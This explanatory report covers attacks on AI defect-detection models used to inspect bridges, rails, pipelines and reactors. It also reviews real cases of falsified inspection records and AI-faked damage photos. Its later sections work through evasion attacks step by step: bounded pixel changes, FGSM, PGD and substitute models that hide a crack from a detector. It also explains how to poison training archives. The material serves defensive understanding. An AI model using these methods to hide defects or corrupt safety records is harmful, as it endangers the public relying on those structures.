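# Cybersecurity of AI inspection systems: attacks on defect-detection models and the integrity of infrastructure safety records

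## How does an AI inspection system work, and what is its record for?

Bridges, rails, pipelines, reactors and aircraft parts wear out, so their owners inspect them to find damage before it causes a failure. Much of this work is nondestructive testing, which means examining a part without damaging it, for example with X-rays, ultrasound, an ordinary camera or eddy currents (electric currents that a coil induces in metal and that a crack disturbs). Some structures also have fixed sensors that monitor them for damage between inspections, which is called structural health monitoring. Both methods produce more data than people can comfortably read, so operators have begun to use defect-detection models. These are machine-learning models that use sensor data to assess whether, where or how badly an object is damaged.

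The cybersecurity of such systems covers both the finding and the record of it. An attacker might make a model miss a crack or report one that isn't there, or might leave the model alone and change the record afterwards. The record matters as much as the finding because the engineer who decides about a repair has often never seen the crack and works from a record that somebody else made, perhaps years earlier.

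### One weld, from camera to repair order

In this invented example, a crack 12 millimetres long runs along the edge of a weld that joins a stiffening plate to the girder of a steel road bridge. The inspection steps are the usual ones.

A drone carries the system's sensor, a camera, up to the girder and photographs the weld. If glare hides a crack or the drone photographs the wrong girder, no later step can correct the error. Preprocessing software then crops the picture to the weld, evens out the brightness and shrinks the image to the size the model accepts. Careless shrinking can erase a hairline crack, which may be only a pixel or two wide.

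The model gives the image a score, and the system reports a defect if the score is above a decision threshold. An inspector looks at the reported images and may go up to the girder with a probe to measure the crack. Software stores the photograph, score, finding, location, date, inspector's name and model version. An engineer reads this inspection record and then orders a repair, restricts the bridge to lighter traffic, or leaves it in service and sets a date for the next inspection.

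Factories follow the same steps, but faster. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera over a conveyor belt, a decision station that identifies defects, and a quality-control centre that collects the output. A circuit-board component may take less than ten seconds to pass the camera and reach its place on the board, which leaves little time for a person to inspect each one.

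### Two ways to train the model

A supervised model learns from labelled examples. For instance, a skilled inspector marks photographs of welds as cracked or sound, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match those labels. Such models can reach high detection rates, but Alzarooni and colleagues note that they suffer from imbalanced data, because defects are rare and few of the examples show them. They may also do badly on a kind of damage that nobody labelled.

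The alternative is to train only on sound welds and flag whatever departs from them. Tao and Choi (2026), in *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real*, review several families of this kind. One family stores a memory of normal appearance. Software cuts each photograph of a sound weld into small patches, and a neural network converts every patch into a list of numbers, called features, that describes its texture and shape. Those lists form a memory M. For a new photograph x, the simplest version of the anomaly score is

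s(x) = max over patches p of ( min over m in M of ‖f(p) − m‖ )

where f(p) is the feature list of patch p. In words: for each patch, find the most similar patch in the memory and measure the distance to it, then take the largest of these distances. A crack looks like nothing in the memory, so its patch lies far from everything and the score is high. Another family trains a "student" network to copy the output of a "teacher" network on sound images only, and uses the disagreement between the two on a new image as the score.

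These models are convenient because they train only on photographs of sound welds and need no pictures of cracks. However, they measure how unfamiliar an image looks, not whether it shows damage, so a rust streak or fresh paint can score as high as a crack. If photographs of cracked welds get into the training set, by accident or deliberately, the model treats cracks as normal and gives them lower scores.

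The division is not strict. Some developers create artificial defects to make up for the shortage of real ones. Tao and Choi point out that a model trained this way may learn to spot the artificial defects and do worse on real ones from the production process.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose the bridge has eight such welds, and a slow, expensive examination has since established which are cracked. Weld G is the one from the example above. All the scores are invented.

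| Weld | True state | Anomaly score | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | 0.12 | passed | passed | passed |
| B | Sound | 0.21 | passed | passed | passed |
| C | Sound | 0.34 | false alarm | passed | passed |
| D | Sound | 0.46 | false alarm | passed | passed |
| E | Sound | 0.57 | false alarm | false alarm | passed |
| F | Cracked | 0.41 | found | missed | missed |
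| G | Cracked | 0.66 | found | found | missed |
| H | Cracked | 0.88 | found | found | found |

At 0.30 the system misses no cracks but raises three false alarms (sound welds reported as defective). At 0.50 it misses one crack and raises one false alarm. At 0.70 it raises no false alarms but misses two of the three cracks. No setting classifies all eight welds correctly, because sound welds D and E score higher than cracked weld F.

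Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random defective item above a random sound one. Here the model ranks thirteen of the fifteen such pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 87%. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it would stay the same if someone quietly moved the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70. A good AUROC therefore does not show a bridge owner whether the threshold in use is suitable. The owner needs the probability of detection, the chance that the inspection as actually set up finds a defect of a given kind and size, such as a 12-millimetre crack.

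Thresholds for models built on normal examples can also drift when lighting, materials or processes change, according to Tao and Choi. If repainting the girder added 0.20 to every score, a threshold of 0.50 would produce three false alarms instead of one. Raising the threshold until the alarms stop may be the right response, but in a log of settings it looks much like sabotage unless somebody has written down the reason and the test that justified it.

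### Does the model decide, or only advise?

The fullest public account of a model in safety-critical use comes from a nuclear plant. The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 penetrations, small openings for the tubes through which operators control the reaction, and inspectors use ultrasound to check them for cracks. *From Hours to Minutes* (EPRI Journal, 2025) reports that analysts have to read the equivalent of four miles of data per lid, in which the indications worth a closer look occupy about a quarter of an inch, or roughly one part in a million. The journal's publisher, EPRI, is a US research institute for the power industry that helped build the system.

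The American Society for Nondestructive Testing reported that on 3 June 2025 the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection. "Qualified" means that an independent body had tested and approved the method. The model screens all the data and marks suspicious areas, and human analysts make the final decisions. In earlier field trials, according to EPRI Journal, it flagged about 3% of the data on average. Over four miles, that would be about 630 feet, compared with a quarter of an inch of real interest, so almost everything it flags is a false alarm. The developers deliberately set it to favour detection and left people to reject the false alarms.

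To qualify, the model had to flag every known flaw in a blind test before the analysts saw any data. The developers then froze the model so that it always gives the same output for the same data. Slides from EPRI (2025) outline the same qualifying rule, under which a model fails if it misses even one flaw region.

Officially the model only advises, but that describes the 3% of the data it flags. Its role in the other 97% depends on whether analysts still read that data. In the first Ringhals outage, analysts rechecked all the data because they did not trust the model. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and by the second outage the plant relied on it from the start. To the extent that analysts stop reading the unflagged data, the model alone clears it, including any defects it has missed. There is also pressure to stop reading it. In *Evaluation of Machine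 Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) describe automated analysis as a support for human inspectors at present, and warn of a possible shortage of certified analysts.

Alif, Tucker and Hussain, in *Advances in computer vision for comprehensive railway engineering*, judge track inspection to be the railway use of computer vision closest to large-scale adoption. TrackInspect, a pilot that New York's transit authority, the MTA (2025), announced in February 2025, uses sound and vibration instead of images. Smartphones fixed to subway cars record the data, and a model on Google's cloud identifies places where the track may be faulty. Inspectors then check those places on foot, so the model's role is clearly advisory. The model identified 92% of the defect locations that inspectors had found. It therefore missed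 8% of them, but the figure doesn't measure false alarms or defects that both the model and the inspectors missed.

On 5 December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the US rail safety regulator, granted a five-year waiver that lets railroads cut visual inspections from twice a week to once a week if they also run automated measurements of track geometry at least monthly. Track geometry includes the distance between the rails and their alignment. The measurements need not involve machine learning, but the waiver matters for AI inspection because it sets out unusually plainly how a machine's finding becomes a safety decision. Each reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless a qualified person reviews the data and deems it erroneous. The railroad must then verify the defect on the ground, and must protect the track (by repair or a speed restriction, for instance) within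 24 hours, or at once for the more serious class of defect.

The machine's finding therefore stands unless a person overrules it, which gives it much more weight than advice. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), presented the technology as a way to assist inspectors and complement visual inspection, but the waiver also lets it replace half of the required visual inspections.

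Railroads had asked for up to 72 hours to deal with a defect. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), US senators objected that an inspector's finding requires immediate repair or other remedial action, and that the proposal would let trains with hazardous cargo run over known defects for up to three days. The regulator set the limit at 24 hours, counted from when the qualified person has validated the data. Any delay in the review therefore also delays protection against the defect, although the regulator forbids unreasonable delay.

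A railroad may also have permission to automate inspection on a stretch of track without doing so there. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reported in October that the waiver had covered the railroad's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, since 2 August. According to the company's position in the headline, local inspection was not automated.

### What makes a record trustworthy

A record has integrity if it is true to what was measured, complete, attributable and unaltered. For weld G, this means the stored crack length matches the measurement, no photographs are missing, the finding can be traced to the inspector and model version that produced it, and nobody has edited the file since.

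The Federal Railroad Administration requires railroads to report the date of each automated run, the track and its start and end points, the system used, a unique sequence number, and an indication that the equipment was working properly. For each defect, they must add its location, type and size, the measurement taken on the ground, and the remedy. They must also file a list of the inspections they missed. The sequence numbers and the list of missed inspections help auditors see whether any runs are missing from the record, while the equipment status and ground measurements help them judge whether the recorded data are accurate.

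An unaltered record can still be misleading. The regulator describes one way this could happen and forbids it. A railroad may do fewer visual inspections only while the machine finds no more than 2.0 defects per 100 miles. Slower track is allowed to be less regular, so whether a reading counts as a defect depends on the permitted speed. A railroad could therefore loosen the defect threshold by imposing a blanket speed restriction just before the measuring run, then lift the restriction afterwards without repairing anything. The measurements would be accurate and the file unaltered, but the record would give a false picture of the track once trains returned to full speed.

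Digital signatures and similar tools can show that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but they don't help here because the data was already false when it was signed. Checking whether the data is true requires outside evidence. The regulator reserves the right to run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare the data, and railroads must be able to produce a record of the maintenance work that justified lifting a restriction.

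People may rely on an inspection record long after it is made. When the next inspector finds an 18-millimetre crack in weld G two years later, an engineer can use the earlier figure of 12 millimetres to estimate that the crack grows by about 3 millimetres a year. After a failure, investigators use old records to reconstruct the cause. El-Khatib and Madani (2026) warn in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* that manipulated data in a nuclear plant could hide the cause from investigators, though they base this on an analysis of how such plants work rather than on an actual case. Regulators use records to set policy. The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, plans to use the first year's results to judge whether visual inspections can be reduced further. Developers also use records to build and train models. The MTA built its model by combining its sensor data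 with the subway's database of track faults, and inspectors' feedback is still used to train it.

### Where an attacker could act

The standard vocabulary for attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control.

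In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives the answer they want. For weld G, the attacker would alter the photograph so that the model's score drops below the threshold but a person can still see the crack. The attacker needs control over the data that reaches the model in use.

A poisoning attack happens during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples (data poisoning) or takes control of the model's parameters (model poisoning). The attacker may want to make the model worse overall or make it fail on particular items.

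A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that poisoning puts into a model. The model performs normally unless an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, which sets off the hidden behaviour. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, although control of the training code can replace control of the training data. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary operation, or the hidden behaviour would appear without an attack.

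The remaining terms describe how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. A contractor who uploads photographs and receives findings has roughly that level of access, while an engineer at the model's supplier may have close to white-box knowledge. The taxonomy treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test of defences and calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they rely only on interfaces meant for normal use. A high attack success rate in an experiment (the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wants) means less for a working system if the attack required full knowledge.

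Laid along the inspection chain, the possible points of attack look like this:

| Step | What an attacker could change | Name in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Training, before any inspection | Example images, their labels or the training code | Poisoning, including backdoors |
| Sensor | The appearance of the weld, or the camera itself | Evasion if it exploits the model; otherwise outside |
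| Preprocessing | The image on its way to the model | Evasion if it exploits the model; otherwise outside |
| Model | The stored parameters | Model poisoning, including backdoors |
| Decision threshold | The setting | Outside |
| Human review | What the inspector gets to see, or the approval | Outside |
| Stored record | The finding, image, date or identity | Outside |
| Repair decision | The work order, or the entry that closes it | Outside |

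Half the rows lie outside the taxonomy because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to traditional cybersecurity. That is sensible for a document about machine learning, but an inspection operator has to guard against both kinds of attack. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 hides the crack in weld G just as a carefully altered photograph would, and it requires access to a settings file but no knowledge of machine learning.

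Inspection records can also feed back into the system as training data for the next model, as in New York. An intruder who changes "cracked" to "sound" in such an archive falsifies the history of one weld and poisons the training data for the model that will inspect others.

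## Who falsifies inspection evidence, and has AI been involved?

The people who produce an inspection record are best placed to falsify it. They take the samples, X-ray the welds and write the reports, so they can enter a false finding without breaking into anything. All the prosecutions described below concern such insiders. Insiders can now also use generative AI, software that makes or edits pictures on request. The same software makes it easy for people with no part in an inspection to fake convincing evidence of damage.

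### Who gains, and from which error

A missed defect helps somebody who wants an object accepted, paid for or left in service, while people who want it stopped or repaired, or who want others to fear it, benefit from a false alarm.

| Who | What they gain | Access they have | Error they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor paid for passing work | Payment or a bonus without the cost of meeting the specification | Takes samples, runs tests, submits results | Missed defect |
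| Inspector who skipped the check | Pay without the work | Writes the report and supplies the images | Any result that raises no questions, usually "sound" |
| Supplier of a part | Sale of a part that failed its test | Holds the part and the test report, employs the testers | Missed defect |
| Extortionist | A ransom | A stolen password or another way in | Either, as long as the owner can no longer trust the records |
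| Hostile state | Damage or disruption | A break-in, a recruited insider or a compromised supplier | Missed defects to let damage grow, false alarms to stop traffic |
| Prankster | Attention | Only a public channel such as social media | False alarm |

The table includes the extortionist and the hostile state because of what they could gain, but none of the cases below is known to involve either. The roles are also less fixed than they appear in the table. For example, a contractor who is paid for repairs profits from false alarms.

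### Contractors and suppliers who needed a pass

Before paving a federally funded road in Ohio, a contractor must get the state transport department's approval for its asphalt recipe, known as a job mix formula. The contractor tests the mixture, submits the results, and keeps testing while it lays the road. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Asphalt companies agree to pay $30 million* covers two firms that allegedly skipped the recipe tests and repeatedly submitted data copied from earlier recipes, along with false results from the later quality checks. Kokosing Materials settled for $17.5 million over results from 2012 through 2024, and Barrett Paving Materials settled for $12.5 million over results from 2013 through 2025. No court has found either firm liable.

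Two engineers at the state transport department exposed the pattern by analysing Kokosing's test results. Repeated measurements of a real material form a bell curve, with many results near the average and few far from it. According to PilieroMazza, a law firm that summarised the engineers' complaint against Kokosing, the company's results did not follow this curve, and some values appeared to have been copied from several other tests. The engineers thought that using several sources had made the copying harder to spot. They concluded that somebody had manipulated hundreds of submissions.

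The engineers also suggested a motive. Asphalt cement, the binder that holds the road together, costs about $700 a ton, while the stone and sand cost about $15. Using one percentage point less binder would therefore save about $6.85 per ton of mixture, or nearly $70,000 on 10,000 tons. The engineers alleged that weak asphalt would also fail sooner and bring the firm new repair contracts.

None of this shows that the roads are bad. Whistleblower lawyers writing on LexBlog point out that the government did not need to show that the highway was defective to recover its money, because the alleged fraud was in the assurances that came with the bills. A false test record leaves the condition of the road unknown until someone tests it again.

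In a smaller case in Minnesota, Anderson Brothers Construction agreed to pay $1,295,610 over allegations that it falsified asphalt tests from 2017 through 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Asphalt Contractor to Pay Nearly $1.3 Million*. The trade magazine ENR reported that the false results allegedly earned the firm incentive payments for better material and helped it avoid deductions for worse material. A former technician at the firm made the allegations in a 2022 lawsuit.

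For 32 years, Elaine Thomas, director of metallurgy at Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified results to hide failed tests of steel castings meant for the hulls of 30 US Navy submarines. The Navy required the steel to be strong and tough enough to survive events such as a collision. Thomas falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half the castings that Bradken made for the Navy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

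Thomas pleaded guilty in November 2021, and a federal judge later sentenced her to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. The judge called the offence "a crime of pride and ego" by someone who thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. The table above doesn't include that motive, and an auditor looking only for financial motives might have overlooked her.

The fraud came out in May 2017, when a lab employee found altered test cards and other discrepancies in the records. Court filings contain no evidence that Bradken's managers knew earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company disclosed the findings to the Navy but then made misleading statements suggesting that fraud was not the cause. It later admitted that these statements had hindered the Navy's investigation, and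 it paid just under $10.9 million to settle the allegations. By February 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, and it still had to monitor some of the steel.

A supplier can also falsify a single report to ship one defective part. Theodore Stegeman's company made flanges, which are welded cover plates, for the bridge spans of a lock and dam on the Mississippi. In October 2019 it delivered a flange that had failed its ultrasonic test. Stegeman reassigned the employees who knew about the failure and altered the report to show a pass, as he admitted in the plea agreement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hazelwood Company Owner Admits Contract Fraud*. He also told others to fake a test for a second, untested flange, and the contractor installed both.

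The government believed that a cracked weld could bring down the bridge and the dam, while Stegeman maintained that the flanges were not "fracture critical", an engineering term for parts whose failure alone could cause a collapse. Removing, testing and reinstalling flanges cost $238,059. Stegeman had repaid that sum before a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hazelwood Company Owner Sentenced to Year in Prison* (2024).

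### Inspectors who reported what they had not checked

Akram Ahmad worked for an engineering firm that inspected bridges for New York State. A 2012 inspection found defects in the Gilmantown Road Bridge in Hamilton County, and repairs followed in September 2013. That December, Ahmad filed a new report that listed the same defects in much the same language. The state inspected the bridge again in early 2014 and confirmed the repairs. DOT-OIG's *Connecticut Man Charged With Falsifying Bridge Inspection Reports* (2016), a notice by the US transport department's inspector general about the indictment, describes these events. In March 2017, a county jury convicted Ahmad of a felony, offering a false instrument for filing, as Insurance Journal reported from an announcement by New York's inspector general.

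Ahmad's report therefore raised false alarms, which is unexpected from an inspector who cuts corners. The bridge had improved since 2012, so copying the old report overstated its problems, which is the safer error. If a new crack had opened instead, the same copying would have hidden it.

One suspect report also raised doubts about others. Ahmad had led the inspections of 35 bridges in Connecticut, and after his arrest the state decided to inspect all of them again, at an estimated cost of $500,000, or about $14,000 a bridge. The state wanted to be certain, even though a spokesman for its transport department, quoted in Equipment World, called the risk "virtually infinitesimal" because teams carry out the inspections and one person could not compromise them.

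In another New York case, a false inspection record preceded a train collision. On 26 April 2019 Stuart Conklin, a signalman on the Long Island Rail Road, recorded that a rail bond at Speonk had passed his inspection. A rail bond is an electrical connection across a joint in the track, which the signal system needs to detect trains. On 23 May two trains collided there after the system failed to detect the rear of one of them. Nobody was seriously hurt. Investigators found that the bond was broken and had caused the signal fault, and railroad camera footage showed that Conklin had not inspected it during his shift. He pleaded guilty to making a false entry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former LIRR Employee Pleads Guilty to Falsifying Inspection Report* does not say when the bond broke, so it is unclear whether an honest inspection in April would have prevented the collision.

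The case closest to AI inspection concerns X-rays of welds on new gas pipelines in New York City and Westchester County. Prosecutors allege that two inspectors repeatedly X-rayed one weld twice and passed off the second set of films as showing another weld, a practice known in the trade as "radaring" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Safety Inspectors Charged With Fabricating Hundreds Of Gas Pipeline Test Results*, August 2025). The indictment covers hundreds of welds between 2016 and 2023. Both men are presumed innocent.

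A defect-detection model would not by itself stop such a fraud. If someone filed a second film of a sound weld under a different joint, the model would correctly classify the weld as sound, but the record would still be false. A more accurate model would not help, because the false part of the record is the weld's identity.

Poor image quality is another reason for falsifying inspection results. A technician on the Mariner East gas pipeline admitted in 2020 that he had falsified X-ray results about 77 times because the original X-rays were flawed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Radiograph Technician on Natural Gas Pipeline Admits Falsifying Testing Results* (2020). The flaws were apparently in the images, and his guilty plea does not establish whether any welds were defective.

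### Pictures made or edited with AI

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. Soon afterwards, a picture that seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, spread on social media. Network Rail, which operates Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge, according to the fact-checking site Misbar (2025). Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact. The checks took about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*. The line then reopened fully.

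AI probably produced the picture, but this is unproven. The law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (17 December 2025) that the picture's precise origin was unverified, that people suspected AI, and that no formal investigation had begun. A BBC reporter had run the picture through a chatbot, which identified signs of AI generation, and had also visited the bridge. The visit is much stronger evidence than the chatbot's output. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) blamed a prankster, which is plausible, but the motive is hard to establish because nobody has publicly identified the person responsible.

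Lord Hendy, a British transport minister, answered a parliamentary question about the incident on 22 December. In his reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), he called the picture AI-generated, without the reservation CMS had expressed. He said Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. Response teams slow or stop trains and send staff to look, while Network Rail compares the report with what drivers have seen, security cameras, structural monitoring systems and digital analysis.

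If a phone call would have had the same effect, AI was not essential to the disruption, though it probably made the claim more believable, and a picture spreads further than a call. Stopping the trains was still reasonable, since an hour and a half of delay does far less harm than a train on a broken bridge. But the same caution lets almost anyone with a plausible picture cause a delay, and someone who wanted disruption could try it more than once. Under the minister's list of cross-checks, operators can use structural monitoring sensors to dismiss false reports of damage as well as to find real damage, provided they can trust the sensors.

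In May 2026, a fake video of the Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge in China collapsing caused widespread alarm. Police detained the person who had made it with AI, according to *AI-Generated Fake Video of Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge Collapse Causes Public Panic* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The entry lists public panic and damage to the region's reputation as the harms, and does not mention a mistaken decision by the bridge's operator.

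Residents of Gurugram, a city near Delhi, file complaints on a city portal, and staff upload photographs as proof that they have resolved them. An assistant sanitation inspector uploaded photographs altered with AI to show an illegal dumping site as clean, although nobody had cleared it. According to ThePrint's *Gurugram sanitation officer sacked for using AI images to ‘resolve’ issues* (2026), a complaint about the waste led to an exchange between officials, who eventually realised that the photograph was fake. The inspector admitted editing the photographs, and city officials said he had been doing so for some time.

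The city immediately dismissed four contract workers, Punjab Kesari's *MCG कर्मचारी कर रहे थे फर्जीवाड़ा* (2026) reported on 1 July. OECD's *Gurugram Municipal Staff Fired for AI-Driven Fraud and Misconduct* attributes the four dismissals to a combination of AI-edited photographs and faked attendance, but ThePrint connects only one named employee with the photographs. Another had used a phone app that reports a false GPS position, so the city's attendance system recorded him at work when he was absent. In October, Amar Ujala's *सीएम का एक्शन* (2026) reported action against a Gurugram sanitation inspector for using AI to make it look as if dirt had been cleared. This may be a new case or a later stage of the same one.

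A photograph can close an infrastructure repair order just as one closed the complaint about the rubbish dump in Gurugram. The employee there also used an app to fake a GPS position and defeat a location check. Inspection software often relies on a phone's or drone's location to link a photograph to a particular structure, so it may be vulnerable to the same method.

### When does going to look settle the matter?

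| Case | Forged item | Who believed it | Direction of the error | Would a visit settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton County bridge, 2013 | Written report | State transport department | False alarm | Yes: state inspectors saw the repairs |
| Ohio asphalt, 2012–2025 (alleged) | Test figures | State transport department | Missed defect, if the asphalt was poor | No: it takes new tests of the material |
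| Bradken steel, 32 years | Test results | Shipbuilders and the Navy | Missed defect | No: it took 50,000 hours of engineering work |
| Mississippi lock and dam, 2019 | Ultrasonic reports | Contractor and army engineers | Missed defect | Only with removal and a new test |
| Long Island rail bond, 2019 | Entry in an inspection report | Railroad | Missed defect, if the bond was already broken | Probably, but the known check came after the collision |
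| New York gas welds, 2016–2023 (alleged) | Identity of X-ray films | Gas utility | Unknown | No: it takes new X-rays |
| Lancaster bridge, 2025 | Picture | Network Rail | False alarm | Yes, in about an hour and a half |
| Gurugram dumping site, 2026 | Photographs | City officials | Missed defect | Yes: the waste was still there |

A site visit can expose a false record when the condition is visible from outside, such as a collapsed wall or a heap of waste, but not when the record concerns the toughness of steel or the inside of a weld. Owners pay for nondestructive testing because they cannot see hidden damage, so false records are hardest to check for the inspections they depend on most. Checking those records takes a second test, which may mean digging up a pipe or taking a bridge apart.

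False alarms also tend to be discovered sooner, because they give people a reason to check. The Lancaster picture lasted less than two hours and the Hamilton County report a few months. A false "sound" rating removes that reason, and the fraud at Bradken lasted for decades and the alleged fraud in Ohio for more than a decade. There are too few cases to separate this effect from the difference between visible and hidden conditions, since both false alarms concerned damage that anyone on the spot could see.

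People who happened to see the evidence exposed most of these frauds: a colleague in the lab, the customer's engineers, a former technician, and someone who complained about the waste. Stegeman evidently understood this risk, since he moved the witnesses. With automated inspection, fewer people handle the raw data, which leaves fewer who can falsify a result by hand or who might notice that something is wrong.

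### Has anyone attacked a working defect-detection model?

None of the people in these cases attacked an AI model. They tried to deceive other people by changing results, copying data, mislabelling films or making fake pictures. But a handful of prosecutions and news stories is not a systematic count, so it cannot establish whether there has been a confirmed attack on a working model. Places to look for one include MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies for AI systems, and incident databases such as the OECD's. Even if a thorough search of both found nothing, that would be weak evidence that no attack had taken place.

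One reason is that the OECD builds its database entries from press articles, so an attack that no journalist heard of has no entry. The labels are also unreliable. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* labels the BBC's article about Lancaster "complementary information", but labels a Yahoo article with the same headline and date an "AI incident". A search filtered by label could therefore miss an event that is in the database.

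More fundamentally, somebody has to notice the attack. A successful one leaves an ordinary "sound" rating in the record. If a crack turns up later, the owner will probably blame the model's normal error rate, since models miss defects even when nobody attacks them, as happened in New York's subway pilot. In 2016, a search of court cases and news would have found no sign of the fraud at Bradken, which had by then been running for about three decades.

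The owner may then prefer to keep quiet. Bradken misled the Navy about the cause of its discrepancies even after it had begun to disclose them. An operator who discovered a manipulated model would have similar worries about liability, and might also have a legitimate reason to stay silent, such as not wanting to reveal a weakness before fixing it.

A lack of public reports does little to rule out a single attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the public learns of one attack in five. If there has been exactly one attack, the chance of hearing nothing is 80%, compared with 100% if there have been none. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of an attack only from 50% to about 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8). A lack of reports is stronger evidence against many attacks. With ten independent attacks, the chance of hearing of none is 0.8¹⁰, or about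 11%, so someone who initially thought ten attacks and no attacks equally likely should lower the probability of ten from 50% to about 10%. If one group carried out all ten by the same method, the attacks would tend to stay hidden together, and the lack of reports would be weaker evidence.

There are also reasons to think such attacks really are rare so far. Few safety-critical inspections depend on a model alone, and even at Ringhals people make the final decisions. It is also easier for an inspector to submit the same film twice than to learn how to deceive a neural network. Attacks could become more common as operators let models clear more data without human review, and as operators get better at catching duplicate films and copied figures.

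## Can small changes to the data hide a defect?

Small changes to an image can hide a defect in laboratory tests. Researchers have changed each pixel of the test photographs by less than 1% of its range and nearly reversed the rankings of detectors that otherwise rank almost every defective part above almost every sound one. However, most of these tests give the attacker full knowledge of the model and write access to the image file, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to hide a crack.

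### Many tiny changes add up

Evasion is an optimisation problem with a limit on the size of the change. Write the photograph as a list x of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the score as s and the threshold as τ. The attacker looks for a change δ that

minimises s(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

and succeeds if s(x + δ) < τ. The limit ε is the attack's budget. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 2/255, the attacker may make any pixel up to two steps lighter or darker.

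Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. To lower the score, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and lightens each pixel that has a negative one, by the full 2/255. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.00008, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by about 0.78. A defect that scored 1.2 now scores 0.42, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the defect. For any linear score, the largest possible drop is ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), where ε is the maximum change to each pixel and the w's are the weights.

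Random noise of the same strength barely changes this detector's score. If each pixel moves two steps up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.008, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. A detector can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still be easy to attack.

Whether the attack hides a defect also depends on how far the score starts above the threshold. With a budget of one step, the score falls only to 0.81 and the system still reports the defect. The system would also report a defect whose score started at 1.4, because the two-step attack lowers it only to 0.62. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the original defect even after the two-step attack, but would cause more false alarms.

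### From a weighted sum to a neural network

For very small changes to an image, a neural network behaves almost as if it had a fixed weight for each pixel. These weights are given by the gradient of the score, written ∇s(x), which is how fast the score rises as each pixel gets lighter. The software used to train networks already calculates gradients, so an attacker with a copy of the model can get them with almost no extra work.

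The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, calculates the gradient once and spends the whole budget in a single step. But the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one big step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign ∇s(xₜ) )

Here α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change (lighter or darker). The projection Π brings any pixel outside the budget, or beyond pure black or white, back within those limits. Changing the minus to a plus makes the same procedure raise the score of a sound part and cause a false alarm.

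Some detectors have no usable gradient. For example, when a detector compares each patch of an image with stored normal patches, the closest match can switch abruptly as the image changes. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, trained a small substitute network to predict the distance to the closest patch, then ran PGD through it. The substitute ranked patches in much the same order as the real detector (a rank correlation above 0.85 in every category), and the attack worked. A missing gradient therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can build a substitute.

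### A test structure in Los Alamos

The best-known early demonstration for structural health monitoring, *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (Champneys, Green and colleagues, 2021), used vibration recordings instead of pictures. The recordings came from a three-storey test structure at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A machine shook the base while sensors measured the movement of each floor. A bumper between two storeys imitated damage, and a smaller gap represented worse damage. In other runs, the experimenters added weights or weakened columns to imitate harmless variation.

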